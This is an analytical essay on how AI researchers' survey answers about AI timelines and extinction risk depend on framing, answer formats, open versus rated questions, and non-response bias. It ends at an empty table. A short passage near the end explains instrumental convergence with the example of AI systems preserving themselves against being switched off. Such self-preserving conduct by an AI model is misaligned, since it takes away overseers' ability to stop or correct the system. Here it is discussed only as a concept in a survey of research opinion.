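Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they list several differences between the questions. Only the respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first forecast four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then named a job that they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking of a job that machines would struggle with gave them a concrete reason to choose a late date. Grace and colleagues add in the preprint that some people may have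 been thinking of when employers would actually replace workers, although the instructions were to consider only what was feasible.

In *AI Impacts Survey*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the forecasts of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations make no sense together. He thinks readers should mostly use 2047 and disregard 2116, except to compare it with answers to the same question in other years. Researchers who cite the survey also seem to prefer the tasks forecast. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the preprint and found seven that reported either forecast. Six gave only the forecast for tasks, and the seventh gave both.

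Because the answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction alone isn't enough to tell which. Another part of the survey gives some independent support for the earlier date. It asked people how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Projecting each answer forward at a constant speed gives a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 years for all tasks and far from the 93 for all occupations. The comparison is rough, because an area such as speech recognition or reinforcement learning could reach human level long before machines can do everything.

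The April 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites the 69-year gap as evidence that framing strongly affects expert surveys. But it describes HLMI as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The ESPAI's definition is far stricter, since it requires machines to beat people at every task. If the survey had compared "most professions" with "all labor", a long delay between the two would have been reasonable, and the gap would be much weaker evidence of a framing effect.

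### How three numbers per person become one date

Dates like 2047 and 2116 come out of a calculation that no respondent saw. AI Impacts first turns each person's three points into a continuous curve, using a gamma distribution. This is a standard shape for waiting times, with no probability before time zero and a long tail to the right. Its density at time t is proportional to t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ), where k sets the shape and θ stretches or squeezes the curve. For each respondent, the analysis finds the k and θ that minimize

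(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))².

Here each p is the probability paired with time t in the person's answer, and F(t) is the fitted probability that the milestone has arrived by then. The team then averages everyone's curves, year by year, and finds the date when the average reaches 50%.

The gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't match three points, and some of the fits are bad. Adamczewski shows one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduces the chance of it not happening by then from one in ten to one in 5,000. Adamczewski tried more flexible curves that pass through all three points and, separately, a different penalty for misses. Neither made much difference to the combined forecast, so the gamma distribution does not explain the strange dates.

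Averaging matters much more. If one person is certain that machines will do every job in exactly 20 years and another is certain that it will take 200, their average curve jumps to 50% at year 20 and stays there until year 200, although neither person ever thinks the odds are even. The real answers about occupations look somewhat like this. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. The 50% date of 2116 mostly reflects how many people are in each cluster, and a fairly small shift between the clusters could move it by decades.

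Adamczewski's preferred version uses the median probability for each year instead of the mean, and pools the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight. It gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. But Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean here, and pooling produces a date between the two questions' answers without resolving the contradiction between them.

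The pooled answers for 2048 also vary widely, with the middle half ranging from 1% to 60%. Some of that spread is real disagreement, and some comes from combining answers to different questions. Adamczewski notes that a purist might therefore call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than divided.

### Does this count against the extinction answers?

Respondents typed a single percentage for extinction risk, so the choices about fitting curves don't directly affect those figures. The two timing formats don't apply either, because AI Impacts has never asked by what year the risk of extinction will reach 5%.

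The timing results do raise a more general doubt about whether researchers have stable probabilities for such things at all. Grace and colleagues accept this, and list the framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of the survey's forecasts. Researchers who give inconsistent answers about when AI will be able to do their jobs are probably inconsistent about human extinction too.

The size of the problem is easy to exaggerate, though, because gaps of 17 and 69 years can't be compared with gaps in percentages. Where a curve is nearly flat, a modest difference in probability becomes a huge difference in dates. It is fairer to compare the probabilities at a given date:

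- **Format.** After 17 years, the average curve for HLMI stood at 50% with fixed probabilities and at roughly 30% with fixed years. In odds (the chance of something happening divided by the chance of it not happening), that is a factor of about 2.3.
- **Tasks or occupations.** In 2047, the average curve for all tasks stood at 50% and the one for all occupations at just under 20%, a factor of a little over 4.
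- **Extinction.** The mean answers to the four extinction questions in 2023 ran from 9% to 19.4%, a factor of about 2.4.

By this measure, the extinction answers vary about as much as the HLMI forecasts do between formats, and less than the forecasts for tasks and occupations. If some untried wording shifted the odds by a factor of 4, an answer of 5% would rise to about 17% or fall to about 1.3%. Nobody knows whether framing effects carry over between subjects in this way, but the calculation illustrates what "unstable" could mean for the headline number.

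The extinction questions also depend on timing to different degrees. Uncertainty about the date should hardly matter for the broad outcome question, which takes HLMI as given and asks about the long run. The general extinction question requires respondents to allow for advanced AI never arriving, but only the hundred-year question requires them to judge when it might arrive.

Someone who thinks HLMI would have a 10% chance of causing extinction soon after it arrives, and who sees no risk from weaker systems, should answer 10% to the broad outcome question. They should also answer 10% to the general question if they are sure HLMI will come eventually. Their answer to the hundred-year question should be 8% if HLMI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, as the forecast for tasks roughly implies, and a little over 5% under the forecast for occupations. Confusion about timing could therefore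 change their hundred-year answer by about a third, but not the other two.

To test whether the extinction answers are stable and whether respondents pay attention to dates, AI Impacts could ask a random group how many years it will take for the total risk of extinction from AI to reach 1%, 5% and 10%, with "never" as an option. Respondents would have to think about time to answer. If the typical respondent said that the risk would reach 5% in about a century or less, the hundred-year median would look much more reliable. If the typical answer was several centuries or "never", many of the people who gave 5% to the hundred-year question had probably overlooked the time limit.

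## What happens when people answer in odds instead of percentages?

ESPAI respondents give their extinction estimates as percentages. In one study of the general public, estimates fell by a factor of more than half a million when people saw examples of rare events and then answered in the form "1 in X". If AI researchers' answers fell as far, a median of 5% would become about 1 in 12 million.

The study was a side project of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In the tournament, subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) debated threats to humanity and estimated their probabilities. Ezra Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). For comparison, they also asked 912 college graduates about the same risks. The graduates' median estimate of the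 probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%.

The team then showed the same sample a list of ten events and their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10,000,000). This time, participants gave the chance of each catastrophe as "1 in X" by filling in X.

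| Risk by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as 1 in X, after examples | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Both medians fell by nearly six orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but the ratio between them hardly changed. The AI figure was 40% of the total the first time and 50% the second. People seem to have had a fairly steady sense of how AI compares with other dangers but almost no sense of how large any of these dangers was.

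Even when the public answers in percentages, the estimate depends heavily on whether you use the most common answer or the median. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes one of its earlier surveys, in which the most common US answer for the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1% but the median was around 15%, seven times the figure from the graduates Karger surveyed.

### Was it the odds or the examples?

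Between the first survey and the second, Karger's team changed the answer format and added the examples. The participants were also answering for a second time, and the design can't separate the effects of these three differences. Because the same people answered both surveys, the drop can't come from a difference between two groups. But someone who has said 5%, and then gets the same question with a list of freak accidents, may well conclude that the first answer was too high.

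In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger describes a later test in which the team cut the rarest events from the list of examples. Several people then chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have been anchoring, letting a number they had just seen pull their answer toward it. Or, as Karger suggests, they may have just wanted to say that the risk was very low. In both cases, the answer depends on where the list stops.

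The answer scale can also matter without any examples. In 2000 Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor published experiments in which clinicians judged how likely psychiatric patients were to harm someone after leaving hospital. Clinicians whose scale had finer steps among the small probabilities gave lower answers, and instruction in how to make such judgments did not remove the effect. The clinicians dealt with this risk at work, so expertise in a subject does little to prevent the effect. But the shift was tiny compared with the factor of 600,000 in the extinction survey, which a finer scale alone probably can't explain.

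### Why small probabilities are hard to report

As a percentage, 1 in 30 million is about 0.0000033%. Few people would think to type that into a box that seems meant for a number from 0 to 100. The smallest whole number above zero is 1%, which is 300,000 times larger. The "1 in X" format removes this difficulty, because people can state a risk a thousand times smaller by adding three zeros.

This doesn't make odds the better format in general. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies, such as 3 in 10,000, for probabilities below 1%, but warns against using the "1 in X" form to compare risks. People may think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number.

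Lack of practice with small probabilities is probably a deeper problem than the number of zeros. Karger thinks people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000, since hardly anything in daily life requires them to. His example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who was asked on a *New York Times* podcast how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Khan said she was optimistic and then, by Karger's account, answered "maybe like 15%".

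*How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes medical experts who also struggled to give probabilities, in this case about cancer of the oesophagus. They were uncomfortable marking a bare line from 0 to 1 and seemed to space out their marks to look nice. When researchers instead asked them to imagine 100 patients with particular characteristics, they found this very hard, if not impossible, because the cancer was so rare.

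Small estimates can also come out too high for a purely statistical reason, which *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* calls an end-of-scale effect. Near zero, there is much more room to err upward than downward. Suppose four people believe the chance is 1%, but one overshoots by 4 points and another would undershoot by 4 but has to stop at 0. Their answers are 0%, 1%, 1% and 5%, with a mean of 1.75%. The median is still 1%, so this effect is a bigger concern for the ESPAI's means than for its medians.

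Training in mathematics does not seem to remove the tendency to overrate small chances. In 1948, Malcolm Preston and Philip Baratta found this tendency in a gambling game among professors of mathematics, statistics and psychology as well as students. But according to Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, people mostly treat a tiny probability as zero and overweight it only once someone asks them to think about it. A survey question about extinction asks people to think about such a probability.

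### Do Grace's replies hold up?

Grace discusses whether people who say 5% mean a much smaller chance in AI Impacts' FAQ. She thinks this problem deserves attention but is unlikely to be a big issue for the ESPAI, and gives four reasons.

The first is about rounding. Someone whose real guess is 0.0001% but who feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1. It is hard to see why they would enter 5.

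That is right for people who start with a tiny number and round it. The ESPAI's answer box also evidently accepted decimals, since about a quarter of the people asked the hundred-year question seem to have answered 0.1% or less. The tournament's published data suggest the same. More than a tenth of the superforecasters put AI extinction by 2100 below 1 in 5 million without the 1-in-X format, while all but two of the 29 AI experts gave roughly 1 in 1,000 or more.

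But many people may start with a feeling that the event is unlikely, rather than with a number, and then pick a percentage that sounds unlikely, such as 5%. The college graduates are a counterexample to Grace's argument. Their median for total extinction was 5% when they answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. Rounding to the nearest whole percentage can't explain the difference, because 1 in 15 million would round to 0%.

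Grace accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% might stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but says this hardly matters for the results. That is correct, because if three in ten respondents answered 1% and all of them meant practically zero, the mean would fall by 0.3 points and the median would not change.

Her second reason for doubting that people who answer 5% really mean less than 1% is the rest of the distribution. She argues that it would be strange if the many higher answers were also confused attempts at tiny numbers, and also strange if the true distribution had a lot of answers above 10% but few around 5%.

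The first half of this is convincing, because 47% of the people who got the general extinction question in 2023 answered 10% or more, and it's hard to believe that most of them meant one in a million. The second half is weaker. The gap in the middle would also appear if some researchers dismissed the risk and others took it seriously, and forecasts for the automation of all occupations do split into two clusters.

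The argument also protects the mean much better than the median. Suppose that everyone who answered from 5% up to just under 10% on the general question really meant something negligible. The mean would drop from 16.2% by at most about 1.5 percentage points. But 53% of the answers would now be below 5%, so the median, the survey's most quoted number, would fall below 5% too, even with nearly half of the sample still at 10% or more. How far it fell would depend on how many people answered 2%, 3% or 4%.

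The third reason is that the effect is extreme and surprising and, as far as Grace knows, has been seen only once. The point about its size is fair, since no other published test seems to show a drop of nearly six orders of magnitude. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a version with AI researchers, and Karger said in 2024 that his team had not yet tried it on experts or superforecasters. But smaller effects of the same kind are well established, as the clinicians' answers show, and even a tenfold drop would turn 5% into 0.5%.

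Her fourth reason is that respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than the others'. If low-probability examples really changed people's minds, those who think more about AI risk should come across such examples over time and radically lower their estimates.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because finding the risk alarming could be what leads people to keep thinking about it. Reading about AI safety also doesn't necessarily teach anyone the odds of dying from lightning. The comparison does show that the substantial answers don't come only from people who had never considered the matter. A list of examples should also sway someone with a settled estimate less than someone who makes up a number on the spot, which is a reason to expect a smaller effect among researchers than among the public.

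### Do the low answers deserve more trust?

Grace adds that even if the effect were widespread, the lower answers would not necessarily be more reliable. The graduates' low answer for total extinction supports her point, because it is almost certainly wrong.

If the risk of extinction stayed constant at 1 in 15 million every 78 years, the time from 2022 to 2100, humanity could expect to last more than a billion years. A typical mammal species lasts about one million years. Humans are more widespread and resourceful than most mammals, but the answer has to cover asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI.

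An answer of 1 in 30 million implies remarkable confidence that AI won't wipe out humanity this century. Arnold Barnett, who studies aviation safety at MIT, put the risk of death on a commercial flight at about 1 in 13.7 million boardings between 2018 and 2022. By these figures, a given passenger is more than twice as likely to die on a single flight as AI is to wipe out humanity this century. The flight figure is based on billions of boardings, but nobody can check the AI answer in this way because there is no comparable record for machines that outperform people at everything.

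None of this shows that the percentages are accurate. People usually overestimate the probability of rare events, and the graduates' 2% could easily be far too high. Track records don't settle the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between the tournament participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about existential risk.

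Examples can improve an estimate when the true value is known, and they don't always lower it. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that a given person in the US dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than 1 in a million, then raised the estimate to 1 in 70,000 after hearing that lightning kills about 1 in 300,000. Karger's figure was around 1 in 50,000. This is only one person answering one question, but it shows how a relevant comparison can help. Lightning is a much less useful comparison for AI, because a risk that has never materialized has no base rate.

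### The experiment that would settle it

AI Impacts could test this on researchers by randomly splitting the respondents to its general extinction question into four groups. One group would answer in percentages and another as "1 in X", both without examples. The other two would use the same two formats, but would first see a list of events with known probabilities, written in the format of their answers. Comparing the groups would show how the format affects answers, how the examples affect them, and whether the combined effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects.

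If about 1,320 people answered that question, as in 2023, each of the four groups would have 330. The share of respondents putting the risk at 5% or more would be a better measure than the median, which can jump between round numbers. The difference in that share between the two percentage groups combined and the two odds groups combined would have a standard error of just under 3 points, so a shift of 7 or 8 points would be clear, and an effect anything like the one in the public survey would be unmistakable.

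The examples also need to vary. Half of the people who see them could get a list that stops at 1 in 100, and the other half a list that goes down to 1 in 10 million. If the answers follow the lowest odds on the list, as they did for several of Karger's participants, the examples are acting as anchors and the lower numbers are no more informed than the higher ones.

The survey could test which format is more accurate by including a few rare events with known rates. Karger said in 2024 that Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment along these lines, and that some formats looked more accurate than others in the first few hundred people's forecasts, although this might not last. No results seem to have appeared since. Other formats avoid both the percentage box and the row of zeros. Morris mentions asking whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, and Stan Pinsent, a reader of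 the same post, suggested letting people pick an order of magnitude first and then narrow it down. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) include response scales with more gradations among the things that can make geopolitical forecasts more accurate.

After each respondent answers, the survey could show them the same number in the other format, beside an event of about that probability, and let them change it. This may be both the most informative step and the easiest. A researcher who typed 5% would see "1 in 20, a little less likely than rolling a total of three with two dice". If most of these researchers kept their answer, it would be hard to argue that they had meant one in a million.

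## What do researchers say when they are not asked for a probability?

Letting people answer in words is one way to avoid the trouble with small percentages. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and gave them an empty text box. Only 3% wrote about existential risk, which the team defined as advanced AI causing catastrophic or irreversible harm. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) present this as a corrective to the attention such risks get in the media and policy.

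The team emailed 99,516 randomly chosen authors of papers posted on the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024 in four areas: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language. It kept 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited. The group was broader than the ESPAI's because it included scientists in other fields who use AI and social scientists who study it. The open question received 3,718 answers.

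The team sorted the answers by hand after topic-modeling software didn't help. One researcher sorted a tenth of them into 65 categories, which the team discussed and reduced to 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories. The published shares add up to about 137%, so quite a few respondents evidently named two things, although they were asked for one.

The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came 16th with 3.4%, or about 126 people, behind hype (5.1%).

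The ranking depends on how finely the team divided the categories. Karanam, who did most of the coding, points out in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that existential risk missed the top ten. The margin was 0.6 points, or roughly two dozen answers. Four other categories cover related concerns: "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). One "disempowerment" answer mentions the "eventual disempowerment of humans", which would fit the ESPAI's general extinction question.

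The five categories add up to 12%. That is an upper limit, because some answers are in more than one category and others are hardly about catastrophe ("I think the most interesting one is AGI"). A count that followed the ESPAI's wording would probably be between 3.4% and 12%. It still wouldn't rank first if the team merged other categories in the same way, since nearly 25% of the answers were about malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, though some of the people who wrote about malicious use may have been thinking of engineered viruses.

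Karanam acknowledges that the coding involved subjective judgment, and says that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about control or alignment. But the answer given in the post's full title, "Our survey suggests not", is too strong, because asking people what worries them most can't show what they are unconcerned about.

### How can 3% and 5% both be right?

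The London figure is the share of people who put existential risk first. The ESPAI's 5% is a median probability. Both can easily be true of the same group, as in this made-up population of 1,000 researchers:

| Chance they give to extinction from AI | Researchers | Of these, name it as their top worry |
|---|---|---|
| 0% or 1% | 300 | 0 |
| 5% | 230 | 0 |
| 10% | 220 | 4 |
| 20% or more | 250 | 30 |
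| Total | 1,000 | 34 |

The 500th and 501st answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. In the group, 47% give at least 10%, the same share as in the real 2023 answers to the general extinction question. But only 34 people, or 3.4%, name extinction first.

Someone in the 10% row might be almost certain that fake videos will disrupt the next election and see a one-in-ten chance of extinction at some unknown date. That person could honestly write "fake videos". People answer similarly about risks to themselves. Heart disease causes about one in five deaths in the United States, but I doubt that anything like a fifth of Americans would name it if asked what one thing worries them most.

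The 3% figure is compatible with almost any median probability of extinction. The median would be 0% if the other 97% all thought extinction impossible, and 30% if they all gave it a 30% chance but were more worried about a nearer-term problem. So the London result neither refutes nor supports the ESPAI's 5%.

The two results are still a little hard to reconcile. In the ESPAI, a quarter of the people who got the general extinction question put the risk at 19% or higher, whereas at most 12% of the London answers were about anything similar. In the made-up population, 220 of the 250 people who see at least a 20% chance of extinction name some other worry. That is possible, but if they meant the number seriously, you would expect more of them to mention extinction.

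Different people took the two surveys, which may explain part of this. People may also worry more about harms that are close, or that affect their own work, than multiplying probability by damage would suggest. Or some of the high percentages may be loosely held numbers that people gave because they were asked for one. No one seems to have asked the same researchers both questions in a published survey, so it's hard to say how much each explanation contributes.

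The open answers measure salience, or how readily something comes to mind. Few AI researchers think first of extinction when they are unprompted and have room for only one worry. Some bring it up only to dismiss it, like the respondent who was "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI" but about how people use much stupider systems. Salience also depends on what people expect from the technology. About 5% of those who thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Hype was named by 2% of the first group and 10% of the second.

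### Do probability questions hide disagreement?

O'Donovan and colleagues object both to the ESPAI's numbers and to the practice of asking for a probability. They argue that this practice treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides their uncertainty and diversity, and leaves no room for other ways of framing a risk. They think researchers' worries are worth knowing about because of who they are and what they work on, not because they can predict what will happen.

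A probability alone doesn't show how uncertain someone is, because an answer of 5% looks the same in the data whether the researcher thought about it for years or for five seconds.

The point about diversity applies better to how people quote the ESPAI than to the survey itself, because anyone who looks past the median can see the disagreement. An open question also leaves out information, since it doesn't record a person's second worry or how much less it concerns them than the first. The ESPAI did use another framing in 2023, when it asked about eleven worrying scenarios.

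O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. The phrase comes from a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The list of worries fits that reading, but it fits less well with the same survey's finding that 51% agreed AGI is inevitable and only 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI, so some of the 51% may have had something fairly modest in mind.

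Of the London respondents, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Respondents could still be seriously concerned, because people can expect large benefits and large dangers at once. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share who were simply positive.

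### What happens when people rate every worry?

In the ESPAI, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern each of the eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years, from "no concern" to "extreme concern", so they could express concern about several at once. Grace and colleagues found that 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, the highest share for any scenario. Each scenario received one of those two ratings from more than 30% of respondents.

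Several of these scenarios roughly match a category in the London survey, which makes it possible to compare the two formats:

| Worry | Named as top worry (London, 2024) | Substantial or extreme concern (ESPAI, 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| False information | 8.8% | 86% |
| Manipulation of opinion | 1.9% | 79% |
| Inequality | 3.8% | 71% |
| Loss of work | 7.1% | 47% |
| Catastrophe from advanced AI | 3.4% | over 30% |

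The share of people who name a worry first is a very poor guide to how many people have it. In the first column, only 9% of AI researchers named misinformation as their top worry, but clearly more than 9% care about it. Manipulation is an even clearer example. Fewer people named it as their top worry than named existential risk, yet 79% of the ESPAI respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

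Extinction doesn't appear to be the main concern in these ratings, though. Grace and colleagues' chart ranks eleven scenarios from most to least concerning. A powerful AI system with badly set goals causing a catastrophe comes seventh, and AI systems with the wrong goals reducing the human role in decisions comes tenth. The order of worries is broadly the same in the ESPAI and the London survey, with misuse and misinformation ahead of machines escaping human control.

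These ratings cannot be converted into probabilities because, as Grace and colleagues note, a scenario can deserve concern for being likely, disastrous, or both. Two people who both see a 1% chance of catastrophe might choose "extreme concern" and "a little concern." The published data could at least show how people use the scale, since nearly everyone who rated the scenarios later gave a percentage for extinction or a similar outcome.

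A problem can also seem important without seeming urgent. Of the people who read Russell's argument about capable AI systems, 54% called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

### What does agreeing with a statement mean?

Other surveys ask researchers whether they agree with a statement, and the result depends on how strong the statement is. In an early example, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael and colleagues (2022) surveyed 327 people in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language. They asked whether respondents agreed that it is "plausible" that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who took a side, 36% agreed, at least weakly.

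Respondents criticized the item heavily. Some thought "all-out nuclear war" was far too strong and said they would have agreed with milder wording. Others objected to describing AI systems as making "decisions" at all, because people choose the training data, the design and where to use the system.

Michael and colleagues infer from the first complaint that 36% underestimates how many researchers are seriously concerned about the negative impacts of AI. That is probably true of negative impacts in general, but the item was about catastrophes on the scale of a nuclear war, and the complaint doesn't show that the figure is too low for those. The second complaint is more of a problem, because someone could expect a catastrophe involving AI and still disagree with the item if they thought humans would make the decisions behind it.

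The word "plausible" also has no agreed threshold. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of such a catastrophe could reasonably agree or disagree. The 36% agreement rate is close to the 38% of ESPAI respondents who gave the "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance in 2023, but the samples and outcomes differ, so the similarity may well be a coincidence.

As in the other surveys, some researchers were both optimistic and worried. Of those who expected NLP research to have a good effect on the world, 32% thought that a catastrophe on this scale was plausible, compared with 60% of those who didn't.

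In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 experts, mostly academics, whether they agreed with a statement that is much easier to accept: "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". Of these, 78% agreed (77% in the detailed results), with a standard error of about 4 points. Agreeing doesn't commit anyone to a view of how large the risk is, since a person can think that engineers should be concerned about bridge collapses and also that bridges rarely collapse.

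Of the same experts, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI "are generally overstated". Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least one in five must have agreed with both statements, assuming that everyone rated both. The two views can be compatible. Field mentions the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%. Someone who thinks it is 5% could find that figure badly overstated and still want researchers to be concerned. Another possible reason for agreeing with both is acquiescence, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with whatever statement they are shown.

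Field also tested how well the experts knew AI safety terms, including instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals regardless of their final goal. For example, a system trying to cure a disease and one trying to win at chess both do better if nobody switches them off, so both have a reason to preserve themselves.

According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of the term. In the detailed results, however, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had either never heard of it or done no more than hear of it, and the remaining 16% or so knew a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it. Respondents could also accept the idea without knowing the term, since 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI.

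People who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, and Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation is −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The sample also included around ten safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and are much more worried than the rest, and they may account for much of the correlation.

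The survey included a more direct test. Each expert read one of four short passages, of which three were warnings about AI or other technologies and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between the passages were not statistically significant. If skeptics only needed to hear the arguments, the warnings should have had more effect. However, people learn little from one short excerpt, and only 87 respondents continued past this part of the survey.

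Wording matters just as much when researchers are asked how fast AI should advance. In the London survey, about four in ten researchers disagreed that AI should be developed "as quickly as possible" and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew (2025). The 2023 ESPAI asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose slower than the current speed, 27% the current speed and 39% faster. These results can be compatible, even though the first appears to lean toward caution and the second slightly toward faster progress. Only 16% of ESPAI respondents chose "much faster", and a researcher who would like somewhat faster progress can still disagree with developing AI "as quickly as possible".

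## Who answered, and could that have produced the result?

Most of the researchers invited to these surveys did not answer. Grace and colleagues got replies from 17% of the people they contacted in 2022 and 15% in 2023, and the University College London team had an even lower response rate. If researchers who see little danger are less likely to reply, the published answers overstate how worried the field is, an error called non-response bias.

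| | ESPAI 2022 | ESPAI 2023 | London 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 4,271 | 18,459 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started | – | 3,270 (18%) | 7,595 (8%) |
| Answered at least one question | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) | – |
| Finished | 536 (13%) | 2,650 (14%) | 5,318 (5%) |
| Kept for analysis | – | – | 4,260 (4%) |

AI Impacts uses the 4% figure for London, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. It is fairer to compare only people who finished, who made up 5% for London and 14% for the 2023 ESPAI. The London team offered no payment, which probably explains part of the difference.

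AI Impacts argues that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this kind. Its main benchmark is a 2003 white paper by Michael Hamilton, who found a median response rate of 26% across 199 online surveys. Surveys with longer invitation lists tended to get lower rates, and he expected about 10% for lists of more than 20,000 people. The benchmark is old, but the preprint by Grace and colleagues also cites a survey of American life scientists that got 15.7%. The ESPAI's rate therefore looks ordinary, but surveys with ordinary response rates can still be biased.

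### What a response rate can and can't tell you

For an average, the bias from non-response is

bias = (1 − r) × (mean of respondents − mean of non-respondents),

where r is the response rate. A low r makes the first factor large, but the bias is still zero if the two groups hold the same views on average. In 2023 the mean answer to the general extinction question was 16.2%. If the silent researchers would have averaged 8%, the bias is 0.85 × 8.2, or about 7 points, and the true mean is about 9%. If they would have averaged 16.2%, there is no bias at all. The response rate gives only the first factor.

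Response rate alone can be a poor guide to a survey's accuracy, as two election polls with similar rates show. In 1936 the *Literary Digest* mailed about 10 million ballots and got back roughly 2.4 million. It predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt with 57% of the vote, but Roosevelt won with 61%. The *Columbus Dispatch*, an Ohio newspaper, also got back about a quarter of the ballots it mailed. Penny Visser, Jon Krosnick and colleagues found in 1996 that its forecasts had missed by less than 2 percentage points on average, while telephone polls with much higher response rates had missed by about 5.

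Robert Groves in 2006, and Groves and Emilia Peytcheva in 2008, collected studies that had some independent information, such as official records, about the people who didn't reply. The response rate was a poor predictor of how much the missing replies biased the results. Most of the variation in bias was between questions in the same survey, so a survey can be accurate on one subject and badly off on another.

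Bias is most likely when what a survey measures also affects who replies. Surveys overstate how many people do volunteer work, for example, because volunteers are more willing to fill in surveys. In the ESPAI, a researcher's interest in the far future of AI could affect both whether they reply and how much risk they see.

### How much bias would it take?

In the 2023 survey, 57.8% of respondents gave the "extremely bad" outcome a probability of at least 5%. Since 15% of the researchers invited responded, those who gave that answer make up about 9% of everyone invited. The true share could be anywhere from about 9%, if all the nonrespondents would have answered below 5%, to about 94%, if all of them would have answered 5% or more.

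These limits are the only ones that need no assumptions about the silent researchers, and they are too wide to be much use. It is more helpful to ask how much keener to reply the worried researchers would have to be. Let q be the true share of invited researchers who would answer at least 5%, let a be the response rate in this group, and let b be the response rate among everyone else. The share p among respondents is then

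p = aq / (aq + b(1 − q)).

Dividing p by 1 − p gives

p / (1 − p) = (a / b) × q / (1 − q).

The true median falls below 5% when q is less than one half, which makes the last fraction less than 1. This happens when

a / b > p / (1 − p).

With p = 0.578, the threshold is 0.578/0.422, or 1.37. If worried researchers were more than 1.37 times as likely to reply as the others, the true median is below 5%. At that threshold, about 17% of the worried researchers and 13% of the rest would have replied.

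A much smaller difference in response rates could have produced the 10% median on the loss-of-control question. Since 51.4% of those who answered it gave at least 10%, researchers with that view need only have been about 1.06 times (0.514/0.486) as likely to respond as the others. Response rates of 15.4% for them and 14.6% for the others would be enough, and no survey of this kind could rule out a difference that small.

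The table shows what the true shares would be for several ratios, assuming that the same ratio applies at each cutoff.

| How much likelier the worried are to reply | Broad outcome, at least 5% | Loss of control, at least 10% | Broad outcome, at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
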